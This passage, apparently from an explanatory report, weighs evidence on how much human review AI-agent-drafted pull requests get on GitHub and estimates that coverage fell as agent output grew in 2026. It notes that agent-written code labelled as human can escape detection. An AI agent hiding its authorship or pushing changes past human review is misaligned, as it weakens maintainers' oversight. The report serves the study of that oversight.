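GitHub's public records show comments and formal reviews, but much reviewing produces neither. A maintainer may read a change carefully, find no problems and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues had no way to identify such cases, so they had to count them as unreviewed, or as agent-only if an AI tool had commented. Their figure of 30 percent human participation is therefore a minimum, and the true figure could be much higher. They warn against treating their results as definitive evidence that human oversight has declined.

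A visible human comment may also mean very little. "Looks good to me" counts as human review whether its author spent five seconds or an hour on the change. Some accounts that look human are automated. Duma and colleagues found and removed more than a thousand comments from such accounts, along with more than a thousand agent-created pull requests labelled as human-written in the dataset. They identified these partly by searching for the names of well-known AI tools, so they would have missed an agent whose user had removed all mention of it.

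Public projects are also a poor sample of software. Many belong to one person who has nobody to ask for a review, and a fault in a hobby project rarely does much harm. Banks, hospitals and AI companies keep most of their code private. The 718 firms in Chen and Stratton's study partly fill this gap. People still write most of the review comments at those firms, which is more reassuring than the evidence from public GitHub. However, all of the firms bought or used a service that analyses how their engineers work, so they may manage review more closely than others do.

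The most serious limit is that none of the studies covers the months when the number of agent-drafted pull requests grew fastest. The studies by Duma and colleagues and by Chowdhury and colleagues both used AIDev, so they are not independent of each other, and its pull requests date from 2025. Agarwal and colleagues' trend ends in early 2026, and Chen and Stratton's records end in March. EconoTimes reports that activity on GitHub picked up around June, when, according to GitHub, models had improved and agent tools had spread.

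The share of changes that people review could have fallen considerably since then. If people reviewed 86 percent of the roughly 18 million pull requests that agents drafted in March, in line with the rate that Agarwal and colleagues found for merged changes in public projects, they did about 16 million reviews. Keeping the same coverage in September would have required about 95 million. If people did only as many reviews as in March, coverage would have fallen to about one change in seven. If they did three times as many, it would have fallen to a little over two in five.
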